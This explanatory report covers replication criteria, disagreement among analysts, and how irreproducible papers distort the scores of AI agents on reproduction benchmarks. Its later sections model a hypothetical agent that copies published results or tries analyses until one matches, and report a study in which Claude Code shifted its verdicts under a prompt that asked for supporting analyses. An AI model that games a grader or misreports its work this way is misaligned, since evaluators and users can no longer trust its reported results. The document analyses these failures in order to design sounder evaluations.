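In machine learning, it can also be hard to decide whether two results agree. Training a model usually involves random choices, so a second run can give a different score. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* notes that papers in the field seldom include a statistical analysis of this uncertainty. Without one, a person who gets 77% accuracy where the paper reports 79% can't easily tell whether the method failed or the random numbers were different. The problem can affect a paper's main claim. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers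 Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In that work, changing the starting point for the random numbers or the scale of the rewards significantly altered how much improvement researchers saw.

The same paper calls re-implementation "highly understudied" and suggests the labour involved is one reason. It mentions Raff's study as the notable attempt and some smaller ones. In September 2026, *Position* (2026), which argues for making machine-learning results easier to verify, still used Raff's study as its illustration. The human base rate for machine learning currently comes largely from one researcher's 255 attempts and 28 reports from a public challenge.

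## How much does the failure rate depend on what counts as success?

When researchers test published claims on new data, the failure rate depends heavily on how they define success. In SCORE's replications, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions. This range is much wider than the difference between the two tolerances used for reproducing results from the original data.

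### About half of the papers, by the usual criterion

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one was willing, commented on each plan before the team preregistered it.

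By the usual criterion, a replication succeeds if its result points in the same direction as the original and is statistically significant, meaning a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. By this criterion, 49.3% of papers replicated. The rate was 55.1% when every claim counted equally. In about 10% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. Replications with newly collected data succeeded about as often (48%) as those with existing data (51%).

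The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted most results to a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. The median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, which fell from about 6% to 1% for the typical result.

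Some of this decline would happen even if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose the true correlation is 0.15 and many teams each study 100 people. Their estimates will scatter around 0.15, but with 100 people an estimate has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be too high, and replications will tend to fall back towards 0.15. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

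Tyner and colleagues expected some of it because they replicated only positive results. But when they recorded every outcome in 200 papers, about 90% were significant, so their selection rule excluded few results. Authors and journals probably filter results more strongly earlier, when they decide what to publish.

Inflated estimates also make replications look more sensitive than they are. The replications had a median power of 99.6%, so a typical one would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original. But the true effect may be smaller. With 500 participants, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.25 nearly every time, but one of 0.10 only about 61% of the time.

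### One replication, several verdicts

Suppose an original study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.10. To compare them, statisticians usually apply Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). On this scale, the standard error is approximately 1/√(n − 3), where n is the sample size.

For the original study, z = ½ ln(1.25/0.75) = 0.2554, with a standard error of 1/√97 = 0.1015. For the replication, z = ½ ln(1.10/0.90) = 0.1003, with a standard error of 1/√497 = 0.0449. These four numbers are enough to work out five of the thirteen criteria.

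The replication succeeds if success means a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Both correlations are positive, and the replication's z divided by its standard error is about 2.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

The replication also succeeds if success means that its estimate falls inside the original's 95% confidence interval. That interval is 0.2554 ± 1.96 × 0.1015, or 0.06 to 0.43 after converting back to correlations, and it contains the replication's correlation of 0.10.

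One criterion counts a replication as a success if the original correlation falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. Here that interval is 0.1003 ± 1.96 × 0.0449, which converts to correlations of 0.01 to 0.19. The original correlation of 0.25 lies outside it, so the replication fails.

The **prediction interval** allows for sampling error in both studies. The combined standard error is √(0.1015² + 0.0449²) = 0.1110, so the interval is 0.2554 ± 1.96 × 0.1110, which converts to correlations between 0.04 and 0.44. The replication succeeds by this criterion because its correlation falls within that range.

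A **meta-analysis** pools the two studies, weighting each by n − 3. The pooled value is (97 × 0.2554 + 497 × 0.1003)/594 = 0.126, with a standard error of 1/√594 = 0.041. This is about 3.1 standard errors from zero, so the pooled effect is significant and the replication succeeds.

The table adds the 15% tolerance that Miske and colleagues used for reproductions from the same data. The replication's correlation is 60% below the original's, far outside that tolerance, so it fails.

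| Criterion | Verdict on the example | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect is significant | success | 74.8% |
| Replication is inside the prediction interval | success | 51.2% |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | success | 49.3% |
| Replication is inside the original's interval | success | 38.6% |
| Original is inside the replication's interval | failure | 28.6% |
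| Replication is within 15% of the original | failure | not used |

### Why the criteria disagree

The strictest of the five criteria treats the original estimate as if it were exact. Even if both studies in the example had measured the same true correlation, and journals had published the original regardless of its result, the original estimate would fall outside the replication's interval about 43% of the time. Recruiting more people for the replication would raise that percentage, because its interval would narrow while the original estimate remained just as uncertain.

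The prediction interval fixes that problem, but it can be very lenient when the studies are small. If the replication in the example had also included only 100 people, a correlation slightly below zero would have counted as a success.

Meta-analysis is lenient for a different reason. It combines the original result with the replication, so the original counts as evidence for itself. In the example, a replication correlation of just 0.05 would be enough for success, although it wouldn't be significant by itself. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how often the combined result is significant when the true effect is zero and the original study found a significant effect by chance. In the worst case they examined, this happened 73% of the time.

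The significance criterion largely ignores the size of the effect. With 500 people, a correlation of 0.09 counts as a success and one of 0.08 does not, though the two are practically the same. Significance was the only criterion that Tyner and colleagues could apply to all 164 papers. The others covered between 66% and 96% of them, so a small part of the spread in failure rates could come from differences in which papers each criterion covered.

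Researchers disagree about how to use so many criteria. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to summarising their results with a median because the criteria answer different questions. He argues that the criterion should follow from the original claim. If the original authors claimed an effect because their test was significant, the replication should apply the same test. If they also included the effect's size in the claim, the replication should check whether the two sizes differ meaningfully.

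van Aert and colleagues are more sceptical of any verdict based on one original study and one replication. They tested seven criteria on sample sizes typical of SCORE and found that none was reliable when the true effect was zero or small, unless both samples were large. They recommend estimating the effect from both studies instead, with a correction for the selection of significant originals.

The result still depends on the method, however. When they applied two such corrections to the SCORE data, the effect was significant in 59% of pairs with one and 73% with the other. Lakens's approach is more practical for a benchmark, which needs a rule for marking answers, but van Aert and colleagues' results suggest that many of those marks will be uncertain.

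There is also no agreed replication rate that a whole field should reach. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a blog post about the SCORE results, points out that nobody can call a rate low without first deciding what rate would be acceptable. Replications should fail more often in a field that tests many unlikely ideas than in one that checks established results before they inform policy.

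### The earlier projects in psychology and cancer biology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that 97% of the psychology project's 100 original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. If success instead means that the replication's confidence interval contained the original effect, 47% succeeded. The replication effects were about half the size of the originals.

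In cancer biology, a replication team met much of its difficulty before it had results to judge. It planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for just four of the 193 experiments.

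*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the completed experiments covered 158 effects. For 112 of these, the team could compare standardised effects, which express the difference between two groups in units of the variation within them. The average was 5.41 in the original studies and 1.19 in the replications, although a few extremely large original effects raised the first figure.

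Twenty-two of the 158 original effects were null results, where the first team had found no clear effect. The usual criterion doesn't work for these, because a second non-significant result could mean either that there is no effect or that both experiments were too small to detect one.

### Were the originals wrong, or the replications?

The psychology results led to a dispute about what the failures meant. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that the project had underestimated how many replications would fail even if every original finding were true, because many replications had used different populations or procedures. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

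To estimate how much such differences matter, they used Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies. When they treated one laboratory's result as the original and another's as the replication, the replication fell inside the original's confidence interval only 65.5% of the time. They therefore expected about 34 of the 100 psychology replications to fail by chance.

They also argued that a single attempt per study was too weak a test. When Many Labs pooled the results from all its laboratories, 85% of the original findings replicated, but only 34% of the individual laboratories' attempts would have counted as successes on their own.

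The project had asked the original authors to endorse each replication plan in advance. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the rest. This was the other main piece of evidence from which Gilbert and colleagues concluded that poor copies of the original studies had biased the project towards failure.

The project's members replied in Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*. They calculated that 78.5% of replications would succeed by the confidence-interval criterion if the only problem were sampling error in both the original study and the replication, but 47.4% actually did.

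They also objected to the comparison with Many Labs. When two laboratories in that project got different results, the second result was larger than the first about half the time. In the psychology project, 83% of the replication effects were smaller than the originals. Random differences between laboratories would push results in both directions, so they can't explain why so many effects shrank. The 85% success rate in Many Labs also came from a small, hand-picked set of studies. A later project with a similar design, Many Labs 3, had a success rate of 30%.

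Authors who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse a replication. Of those who didn't endorse one, 18 had not replied and 11 had raised concerns. Anderson and colleagues added that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six departures that Gilbert and colleagues gave as examples, and that a fourth study had replicated successfully.

Gilbert and his co-authors answered in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that badly adapted procedures could explain the lopsided decline, because they usually weaken an effect. In one replication, students in Amsterdam watched a video of Stanford students discussing Stanford's admissions policy. The original authors had raised concerns about this plan, but the replicators rated it "virtually identical" to the original. A version run in Massachusetts, with the references to Stanford removed, came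 closer to the original result.

This example shows that a replication can fail because of its design, but not how often that happened. The endorsement figures can't establish the frequency either, because authors chose whether to endorse.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, 2020) later tested the explanation directly by repeating ten of the psychology replications whose original authors had expressed concerns about the design. Only one of those ten replications had produced a significant result. Experts reviewed revised plans before any data collection, and several laboratories then ran both the revised and earlier versions.

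Revising the replication plans made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the earlier plans, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78% smaller than first reported.

Flaws that expert review could fix explain very little of the decline in these ten studies. Ten studies can't show what happened in the other 90, and some effects may depend on a time or population that nobody has identified. But SCORE also had its plans reviewed in advance, often used the original materials, and still found that only about half of papers replicated. The later evidence therefore supports the project's members on the main point, that many original effects were too large. Gilbert and colleagues were right that a raw failure rate doesn't measure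 how many findings are false.

### Marking an AI system's verdict

The same problems arise when an AI agent has to decide whether a claim holds in new data, as in ReplicatorBench. In the example with correlations of 0.25 and 0.10, an agent could defend either answer. "It failed to replicate" would be wrong if the answer key relied on significance, but right if it relied on the replication's confidence interval. An agent that didn't know the criterion would be graded partly on whether it guessed which one the evaluator used.

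Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the criterion before the agent starts and telling the agent what it is. If choosing a criterion is part of the task, they should judge that choice separately from the verdict. Fixing it in advance also stops evaluators from choosing a convenient criterion afterwards. In SCORE, that choice could have changed the failure rate by up to 46 percentage points.

Reporting a second criterion helps because a single verdict leaves out too much. Lakens defends using significance together with a comparison of effect sizes. Under those criteria, the example would be reported as an effect in the same direction as the original but much smaller. An agent that reported this would have understood the result better than one that answered only "yes".

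The criterion also has to suit the task. The 15% tolerance was designed for reruns on the same data and is far too strict for new data. Even if both studies in the example had measured the same true effect, their results would agree within that tolerance only about 28% of the time.

An answer key shouldn't label a claim false just because one replication failed. Tyner and colleagues warn against that inference, since a replication can miss a real effect by chance, differ from the original in some unnoticed way or contain errors of its own. Deciding what counts as the same study also takes judgment. They give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus, which a team today could repeat with Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. A successful replication doesn't prove a claim true either, because both studies may use the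 same faulty measure.

For some results, the correct answer is "inconclusive". One of SCORE's thirteen criteria, the correspondence test, allows for this by combining a test of whether two effects differ with a test of whether they are close enough to treat as equal. With the threshold of 0.2 that van Aert and colleagues use, the example passes neither test, so we can't conclude from the data that the effects differ or that they are similar. Tyner and colleagues excluded such cases from the success rate for that criterion. A benchmark that did the same would test agents only on the clearer cases, while one that required a yes or no would reward unjustified confidence.

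## Do skilled people agree about the same paper?

Skilled people often disagree about the same paper. In SCORE's robustness study, at least five researchers independently analysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. For 66 of the claims, at least one researcher didn't reach the original conclusion. People agree more when they only repeat the original analysis, but even then they don't always get the same numbers. A benchmark that grades an AI system against one person's answer will therefore mark some defensible answers wrong.

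### Five analysts for each claim

In a 2018 experiment, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on soccer referees and asked whether players with darker skin get more red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (recounted in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). But a single experiment can't show how common such disagreement is, and its organisers may have picked a question unusually open to interpretation.

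*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* uses a stratified random sample of studies published between 2009 and 2018. Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each study and recruited 457 analysts, who carried out 504 reanalyses. Each analyst received the claim in words, the original data and the article. They first analysed the data as they thought best and drew a single conclusion. They then produced one statistical result to compare with the original, sometimes following instructions about which data or measure to use.

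Reporting errors can explain little of the disagreement. SCORE had already tried to reproduce 91 of the 100 studies, and Aczel and colleagues dropped any study that failed, so almost all of the 100 were verified in the sense used for AI benchmarks.

To compare results from different statistical methods, Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d where they could. For two groups, Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If people who take evening classes average 7.1 on a satisfaction scale, other people average 6.9 and the standard deviation is 2, then d = (7.1 − 6.9)/2 = 0.1. The researchers counted two results as the same if their d values were within 0.05 of each other.

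| What counts as agreement | Reanalyses that agreed with the original | Studies where every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

Of the other reanalyses, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The effects tended to be smaller than the originals, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have favoured more cautious ones.

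Analysts can find similar effect sizes and still draw different conclusions. For a regression, d is roughly 2t/√n, where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error and n is the sample size. The invented paper's coefficient of 0.18 has a t of 3, so with 3,000 employees d is 0.11. Suppose an analyst leaves out 600 part-time staff and gets a coefficient of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.067. Then t is 1.64 and d is 0.07, close enough to count as the same effect. But the new result isn't statistically significant, so the analyst could reasonably call it inconclusive. When the effect is large, an analyst can miss the reported size and still agree with the conclusion. For example, a d of 0.7 is far outside the tolerance if the paper reported 0.9, but the analyst would probably draw the same conclusion.

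### Some papers cause most of the disagreement

Chance alone would produce a gap between the 74% and the 34% in the last row of the table. If every analyst had a 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, independently of the others and regardless of the paper, all five would reach it for 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of claims. All five actually reached it for 34%, so unanimous support was more common than it would be by chance.

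Weak support was also more common than expected. If every analyst had the same 74% chance of supporting the original conclusion, at least three of five should support it for 89% of claims. In the study, this happened for only 80%. Both differences suggest that some papers are much more contestable than others.

A simple model with two kinds of paper fits these figures well. In the model, each analyst has an 86% chance of reaching the original conclusion on 70 of the 100 papers and a 45% chance on the other 30. The average is then 74%, all five analysts agree with the original for about 34% of claims, and a majority does for about 81%. Real papers surely don't fall into two neat groups, but the model shows that average agreement can be fairly high even when experts are almost evenly split on a sizeable minority of papers.

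Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. One plausible reason is that analysts of observational data have more to decide, such as which background factors to adjust for. Large samples didn't help, because they reduce sampling error but not the number of choices an analyst has to make.

Analysts with more statistical expertise were no more likely to agree with the original conclusion either, as far as the study could measure. They rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and most ratings were high, so we can't learn much about beginners from the comparison. Other researchers judged whether a subset of the analyses was acceptable. The original conclusion held up more often in analyses they rated medium quality than in those they rated high quality, though this may be noise. In *Reproducibility and robustness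 of economics and political science research*, more experienced teams likewise found lower robustness. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a better-qualified analyst will settle a contested claim.

The 74% could be too high or too low as an estimate for published research in general. The analysts could see the original analysis, which may have drawn them towards the same choices. But they may also have wanted to find something new, and some of their analyses may have been worse than the original.

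### When the task is to repeat the authors' analysis

Reproduction should leave much less room for disagreement, because the analyst doesn't choose the method. *The reliability of replications* (2025) tested this by having 85 teams try to reproduce the results of one study of immigration and policy preferences. Some teams, chosen at random, received the original code, while the rest received only a description of the methods and results.

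Among teams with the code, 95.7% of the reproduced results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, compared with 89.3% among teams without it. Fewer results matched to two decimal places, 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without. Some of the differences came from mistakes and others from variations in procedure. Even after the researchers corrected for mistakes, only the teams with the code succeeded reliably.

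All the teams worked on the same paper and were randomly assigned to receive the code or not, so access to the code must have caused the gap. It probably also explains part of the similar gap in Miske and colleagues' sample.

Miske and colleagues also have some evidence about disagreement, because more than one team attempted 62 of their claims, from 49 papers. To get a single result for each claim, they applied a series of rules they describe as "maximally generous". If one attempt came closer to the original than the others, on the scale of precise, approximate or not reproduced, they kept that one, which settled 21 claims. For the other 41, the best attempts were equally close. They chose the attempt that relied most on the original authors' materials for 12 of these claims, the one that belonged to a larger reproduction of the same paper for 23, and one at random for six.

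For about a third of these claims, the teams' results fell into different categories. Some of the differences probably arose because the teams had different materials. For example, one team might have had the original dataset while another had to rebuild it. The generous rule had little effect on the claim-level results, because those 21 claims were less than 4% of the 553 that Miske and colleagues assessed.

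### One success is enough for a paper, but not for an agent

Keeping the closest attempt makes sense for judging whether a paper's result can be reproduced, because one success shows that it can. A second team's failure is then better evidence about the team or its materials than about the paper. Keeping the closest attempt makes less sense for judging how reliable the person or system doing the work is.

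If an agent reproduces a paper in 60% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.6³, or 22%. An evaluator could truthfully report any of these percentages, but only the 60% describes what a user should expect from a single run. Someone without an answer key also can't tell which of the three runs was best.

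An agent's best result from several runs still helps show what it can do, as in Muthupandiyan and colleagues' tests on biological tools. But a fair comparison with people has to use the same rule for both. Taking the best of several results for only one side favours that side, whether the results come from an agent's three runs or from several human teams.

### Do AI agents vary less than people?

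In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a separate paper from their work on SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that 73 human teams had already done for a many-analyst study led by Nate Breznau. The teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, and compared most of the agents' results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

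The agents mostly reached the same conclusion as the human teams. Eight of 72 human teams, two of 20 Claude Code runs and three of 20 Codex runs found that the data supported the hypothesis. The estimates were broadly similar, although Claude Code's were more concentrated around zero. Of its estimates, 4% were significantly positive, compared with 16% for Codex and 19% for the human teams.

Whether the agents' methods varied less than the human teams' did depends on the agent and the measure. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, while the human teams tried about 16 each. Two Claude Code models typically shared about 45% of their choices, the same as two human models, but two Codex models typically shared 70%. Of the 174 choices that the researchers tracked, 32 appeared in human analyses but in neither agent's, including adding countries such as Hungary and Poland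 to the sample.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of stock-trading data and six questions about how the market had changed, and found a clearer narrowing of methods. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. In an earlier study with a similar design, 58% of human teams had measured relative changes instead, which no agent did. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice, because they called for an average change per year.

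### Lower variation doesn't mean greater accuracy

One of Gao and Xiao's questions was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both measures are reasonable. Claude Code agents were split between them, so the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. For a group of 35 Codex agents, the same range was only 1.7 points, mostly because 34 of them counted shares. The one that used dollars got 5.8%, close to the result from Claude Code agents that made the same choice.

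The Codex agents agreed because they shared a preference, and nothing in the data made that preference more correct. An estimate's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, and agreement reduces only the variance. Suppose the right coefficient for the invented paper is 0.18. If ten people's answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.03, each answer has an expected squared error of 0.0009. If ten agents all leave out part-time staff and report 0.11, their answers have no variance, but each has a squared error of 0.0049, more than five times as large.

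Agents can also converge by copying. When Gao and Xiao's agents reviewed one another's work, the spread of their estimates barely changed. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within some groups of methods fell by 80% to 99%. But on the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Both groups seem unlikely to have been correcting a mistake.

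Prompts can change an agent's conclusions as well. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues told agents in one condition to look for defensible analyses that best supported the immigration hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly moved, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Codex's verdicts changed little. A grader that checked only the estimates would have missed the change in Claude Code's verdicts.

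Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy had no detectable effect on their estimates. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did find an effect when they assigned agents personas with differing beliefs. Their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human teams with opposing views on immigration. Differences between the two experiments' prompts may explain the conflicting results. In the second experiment, a majority of independent human experts approved 78% of the agents' reports even though the reports reached opposing conclusions, so expert review can fail to narrow the answers down to one.

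### How disagreement limits an answer key

Suppose a benchmark gives an agent a claim and the data, asks whether the claim holds, and uses one human analyst's conclusion as the correct answer. In the model with two kinds of paper, a second human analyst would match the first about 68% of the time. An agent that scored 68% would be doing as well as a person, even though the benchmark would mark almost a third of its answers wrong.

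Using the majority view of five analysts would raise the second person's expected score only to about 74%. The majority is a good guide for the less contestable papers, but for the rest, a different five analysts could easily have reached the opposite majority. More analysts still help by showing which papers are contested. An evaluator can then report those papers separately, or accept any conclusion that a qualified analyst reached by a sound method.

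Grading against a single number is even stricter when the agent has to choose its own analysis. Only 34% of the human reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size, so an agent that came that close a third of the time would do about as well as the analysts. The same score would be poor if the agent had the paper's original code, because the analysis would be fixed and would have a definite result.

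Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two agents, Codex and Claude Code, to reproduce 72 coefficients from the immigration paper that the 85 human teams had worked on. With the code, both agents recovered essentially all of them exactly. With the methods and published results but no code, Codex matched 39% to three decimal places and Claude Code matched less than 1%, though both got the direction and significance right more than 91% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from four data-preparation decisions missing from the paper and its supplement. Reasonable guesses about those decisions changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

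The immigration paper also contains an error that would make a correct agent lose a mark. One coefficient has two stars for statistical significance, although its test statistic justifies only one.

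## What do irreproducible papers do to an AI system's score?

Irreproducible papers lower the score of a system that reports only what it computes, and they can raise the score of a system that copies the published answer. If about a quarter of the papers in a benchmark are irreproducible, a system that is worse at reproducing research can outrank a better one.

### The score as a weighted average

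Suppose a benchmark gives a mark whenever a system reports a paper's published result. Let *q* be the share of papers that are irreproducible, let *a* be the system's success rate on the reproducible papers, and let *b* be the rate at which it reports the published result on the irreproducible ones.

Reproducible papers make up 1 − q of the set. The system earns a mark on a fraction a of them, which adds (1 − q)a to its score. Irreproducible papers add qb in the same way. The observed score, S, is therefore:

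S = (1 − q)a + qb

A system can earn marks on irreproducible papers by copying. Suppose the invented paper comes with an old version of its data, which gives a coefficient of 0.15 instead of the published 0.18. An agent that runs the analysis correctly and reports 0.15 gets no mark, while one that copies 0.18 from the abstract, or tries different analyses until one gives 0.18, gets the mark.

Miske and colleagues counted 73.5% of the papers in the SCORE study as at least approximately reproduced. If we use the remaining 26.5% as q, the share of irreproducible papers, a benchmark of 1,000 papers would have 735 reproducible papers and 265 irreproducible ones.

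An honest system never reports a result it didn't compute, so it has b = 0. If it reproduces 90% of the 735 reproducible papers, it gets about 661 marks and scores 66%. A copying system reproduces only 80% of them, for 588 marks, but it also reports the published result for half of the 265 irreproducible papers, which adds about 132 marks. It scores 72%, six points above the honest system, even though about 18% of its apparent successes are on papers whose results nobody can reproduce.

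### The ceiling and the reversal

Even a perfect honest system would score only 73.5% on this benchmark, because for 265 of the papers, doing the work correctly gives a different number from the published one, or no number. In general, if q is the share of such papers, an honest system can't score above 1 − q.

A score above that ceiling is a warning that either the system is getting marks for irreproducible papers or the evaluators overestimated q. If q is correct, a system that scored 85% here would have got at least 115 of its 850 marks from irreproducible papers, so b would be at least 43%.

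The copying system scores higher overall only when q is more than one sixth, because it loses 0.10 × (1 − q) on the reproducible papers and gains 0.50 × q on the irreproducible ones. When q is 26.5%, it scores higher only if b is above about 28%.

Image recognition tests have a similar problem because some of their images are mislabeled. These faulty items seem to distort scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared old and corrected labels on difficult image benchmarks. On one set of images, correcting the labels gained the best model marks on 26% of the images it had supposedly got wrong. It lost marks on 13% of those it had supposedly got right, because its answers had matched old labels for objects that weren't in the picture. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. On one sample, the rank correlation between the models' original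 and corrected order was 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that model rankings changed drastically, but only on images whose labels reviewers had corrected. Removing the mislabelled images from the full test did not change the ranking by one common measure.

These results are consistent with the formula, since a reversal requires both a large q and systems with very different values of b. Reversals are a more serious risk in reproduction benchmarks because an agent that has the paper can look up the expected answer during the test, which an image classifier can't do.

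### When an honest system fails, is the paper at fault?

Someone who uses an agent to check a paper will want to know how likely the paper is to be irreproducible if the agent fails. In the example, the honest system fails on all 265 irreproducible papers and on 10% of the reproducible ones, or 73.5 papers. The probability is therefore 265/338.5, or about 78%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has occurred. For any system, the formula is:

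P(irreproducible, given failure) = q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

If the honest system reproduced only 60% of the reproducible papers, it would fail on 294 of them, and the probability that a failed paper is irreproducible would drop to about 47%. A failure by a strong system is therefore better evidence against a paper than a failure by a weak one. Copying also makes failures less informative. The copying system reproduces 80% of the reproducible papers, but only 47% of the papers it fails on are irreproducible.

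These percentages depend on q, and SCORE's 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 20% to 34%. Over that range, the 78% figure ranges from 71% to 84%, and the weaker honest system's 47% ranges from 38% to 56%.

Whether analysts have the original data and code matters even more. The table below repeats the calculation, with the same values of a and b, using the rates Miske and colleagues report for papers with the authors' data and code and for papers where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from source data.

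| | Data and code | All papers | Rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreproducible papers (q) | 11.9% | 26.5% | 61.9% |
| Ceiling for an honest system | 88.1% | 73.5% | 38.1% |
| Score of honest system (a = 0.90, b = 0) | 79% | 66% | 34% |
| Score of copying system (a = 0.80, b = 0.50) | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Chance the paper is irreproducible if an honest system fails, a = 0.90 | 57% | 78% | 94% |
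| Same chance, a = 0.60 | 25% | 47% | 80% |

The honest system still ranks first with the authors' data and code, but it trails the copying system by 27 points with rebuilt data. The 94% is probably too high, because rebuilding a dataset is hard and even a strong agent would succeed less often. But if a fell to 0.50, the probability would still be 76%.

The image benchmarks show the same effect. The best of the 103 models in *Hard or Mislabeled?* scored 62.5% on one set of images with the original labels. About half of its errors were on images where none of the accepted answers was correct. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own, so faulty items account for a growing share of their errors.

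### Why one total isn't enough

We can't tell from a total score alone how many of the papers are reproducible, how many of those the system reproduces, or how often it copies the answer for the rest. The honest system scores 66%, but so would a system that reproduces 66% of papers in a set where every paper is reproducible. So would a system that reproduces only 54% of the reproducible papers in the SCORE-based example but copies the answer for all the irreproducible ones.

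Knowing q narrows the possible values of a only a little, to between (S − q)/(1 − q) and S/(1 − q). With a score S of 66% and a q of 26.5%, a is between 54% and 90%.

In RECLAIM, q is the main unknown. Salunkhe and colleagues' rule on copied numbers should keep b close to zero, as long as their automated auditor catches the copying. That prevents copying from reversing the ranking, but irreproducible papers still limit the highest possible score. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. If all those papers are reproducible, a is 41%. If only 64% are, as in the 28 machine-learning challenge reports that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, a is also about 64%.

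Evaluators can separate the unknowns by measuring a on papers that people have reproduced and b on papers that people have shown to be irreproducible. They can then run the same system on unchecked papers and solve the equation for the reproducible share:

1 − q = (S − b)/(a − b)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describe using it to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models. In the example, the estimator gives 0.735 for both systems, from 0.6615/0.90 for one and (0.7205 − 0.50)/0.30 for the other.

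The estimate is much less precise for the copying system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, here a − b, is small. Even if a and b were known exactly, the reproducible share estimated from 100 unchecked papers would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points for the honest system and 15 for the copying one.

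The method also assumes that a and b are the same on unchecked papers as on checked ones. Suppose the honest system reproduces 90% of verified papers but only 70% of the reproducible papers in the unchecked set, because their code is messier. It would score 51%. Some of its own failures would then count as irreproducible papers, and the formula would give a reproducible share of 57% instead of 73.5%.

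Comparing many systems on the same papers could provide further evidence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. Of the benchmark items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. This approach may work less well for reproduction, because a paper that every system fails on could contain an error or just be very hard to reproduce.

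### Three remedies and their costs

Benchmark designers can remove the irreproducible papers, report them separately, or give credit for identifying them. The next table shows how each remedy affects the scores of the two systems and of a useless agent that declares every paper irreproducible. We assume that when the copying system doesn't copy on an irreproducible paper, it correctly reports a failure.

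| Scoring method | Honest system | Copying system | Agent that rejects every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the published result | 66% | 72% | 0% |
| Verified papers only | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Separate scores: reproducible papers / irreproducible papers | 90% / 100% | 80% / 50% | 0% / 100% |
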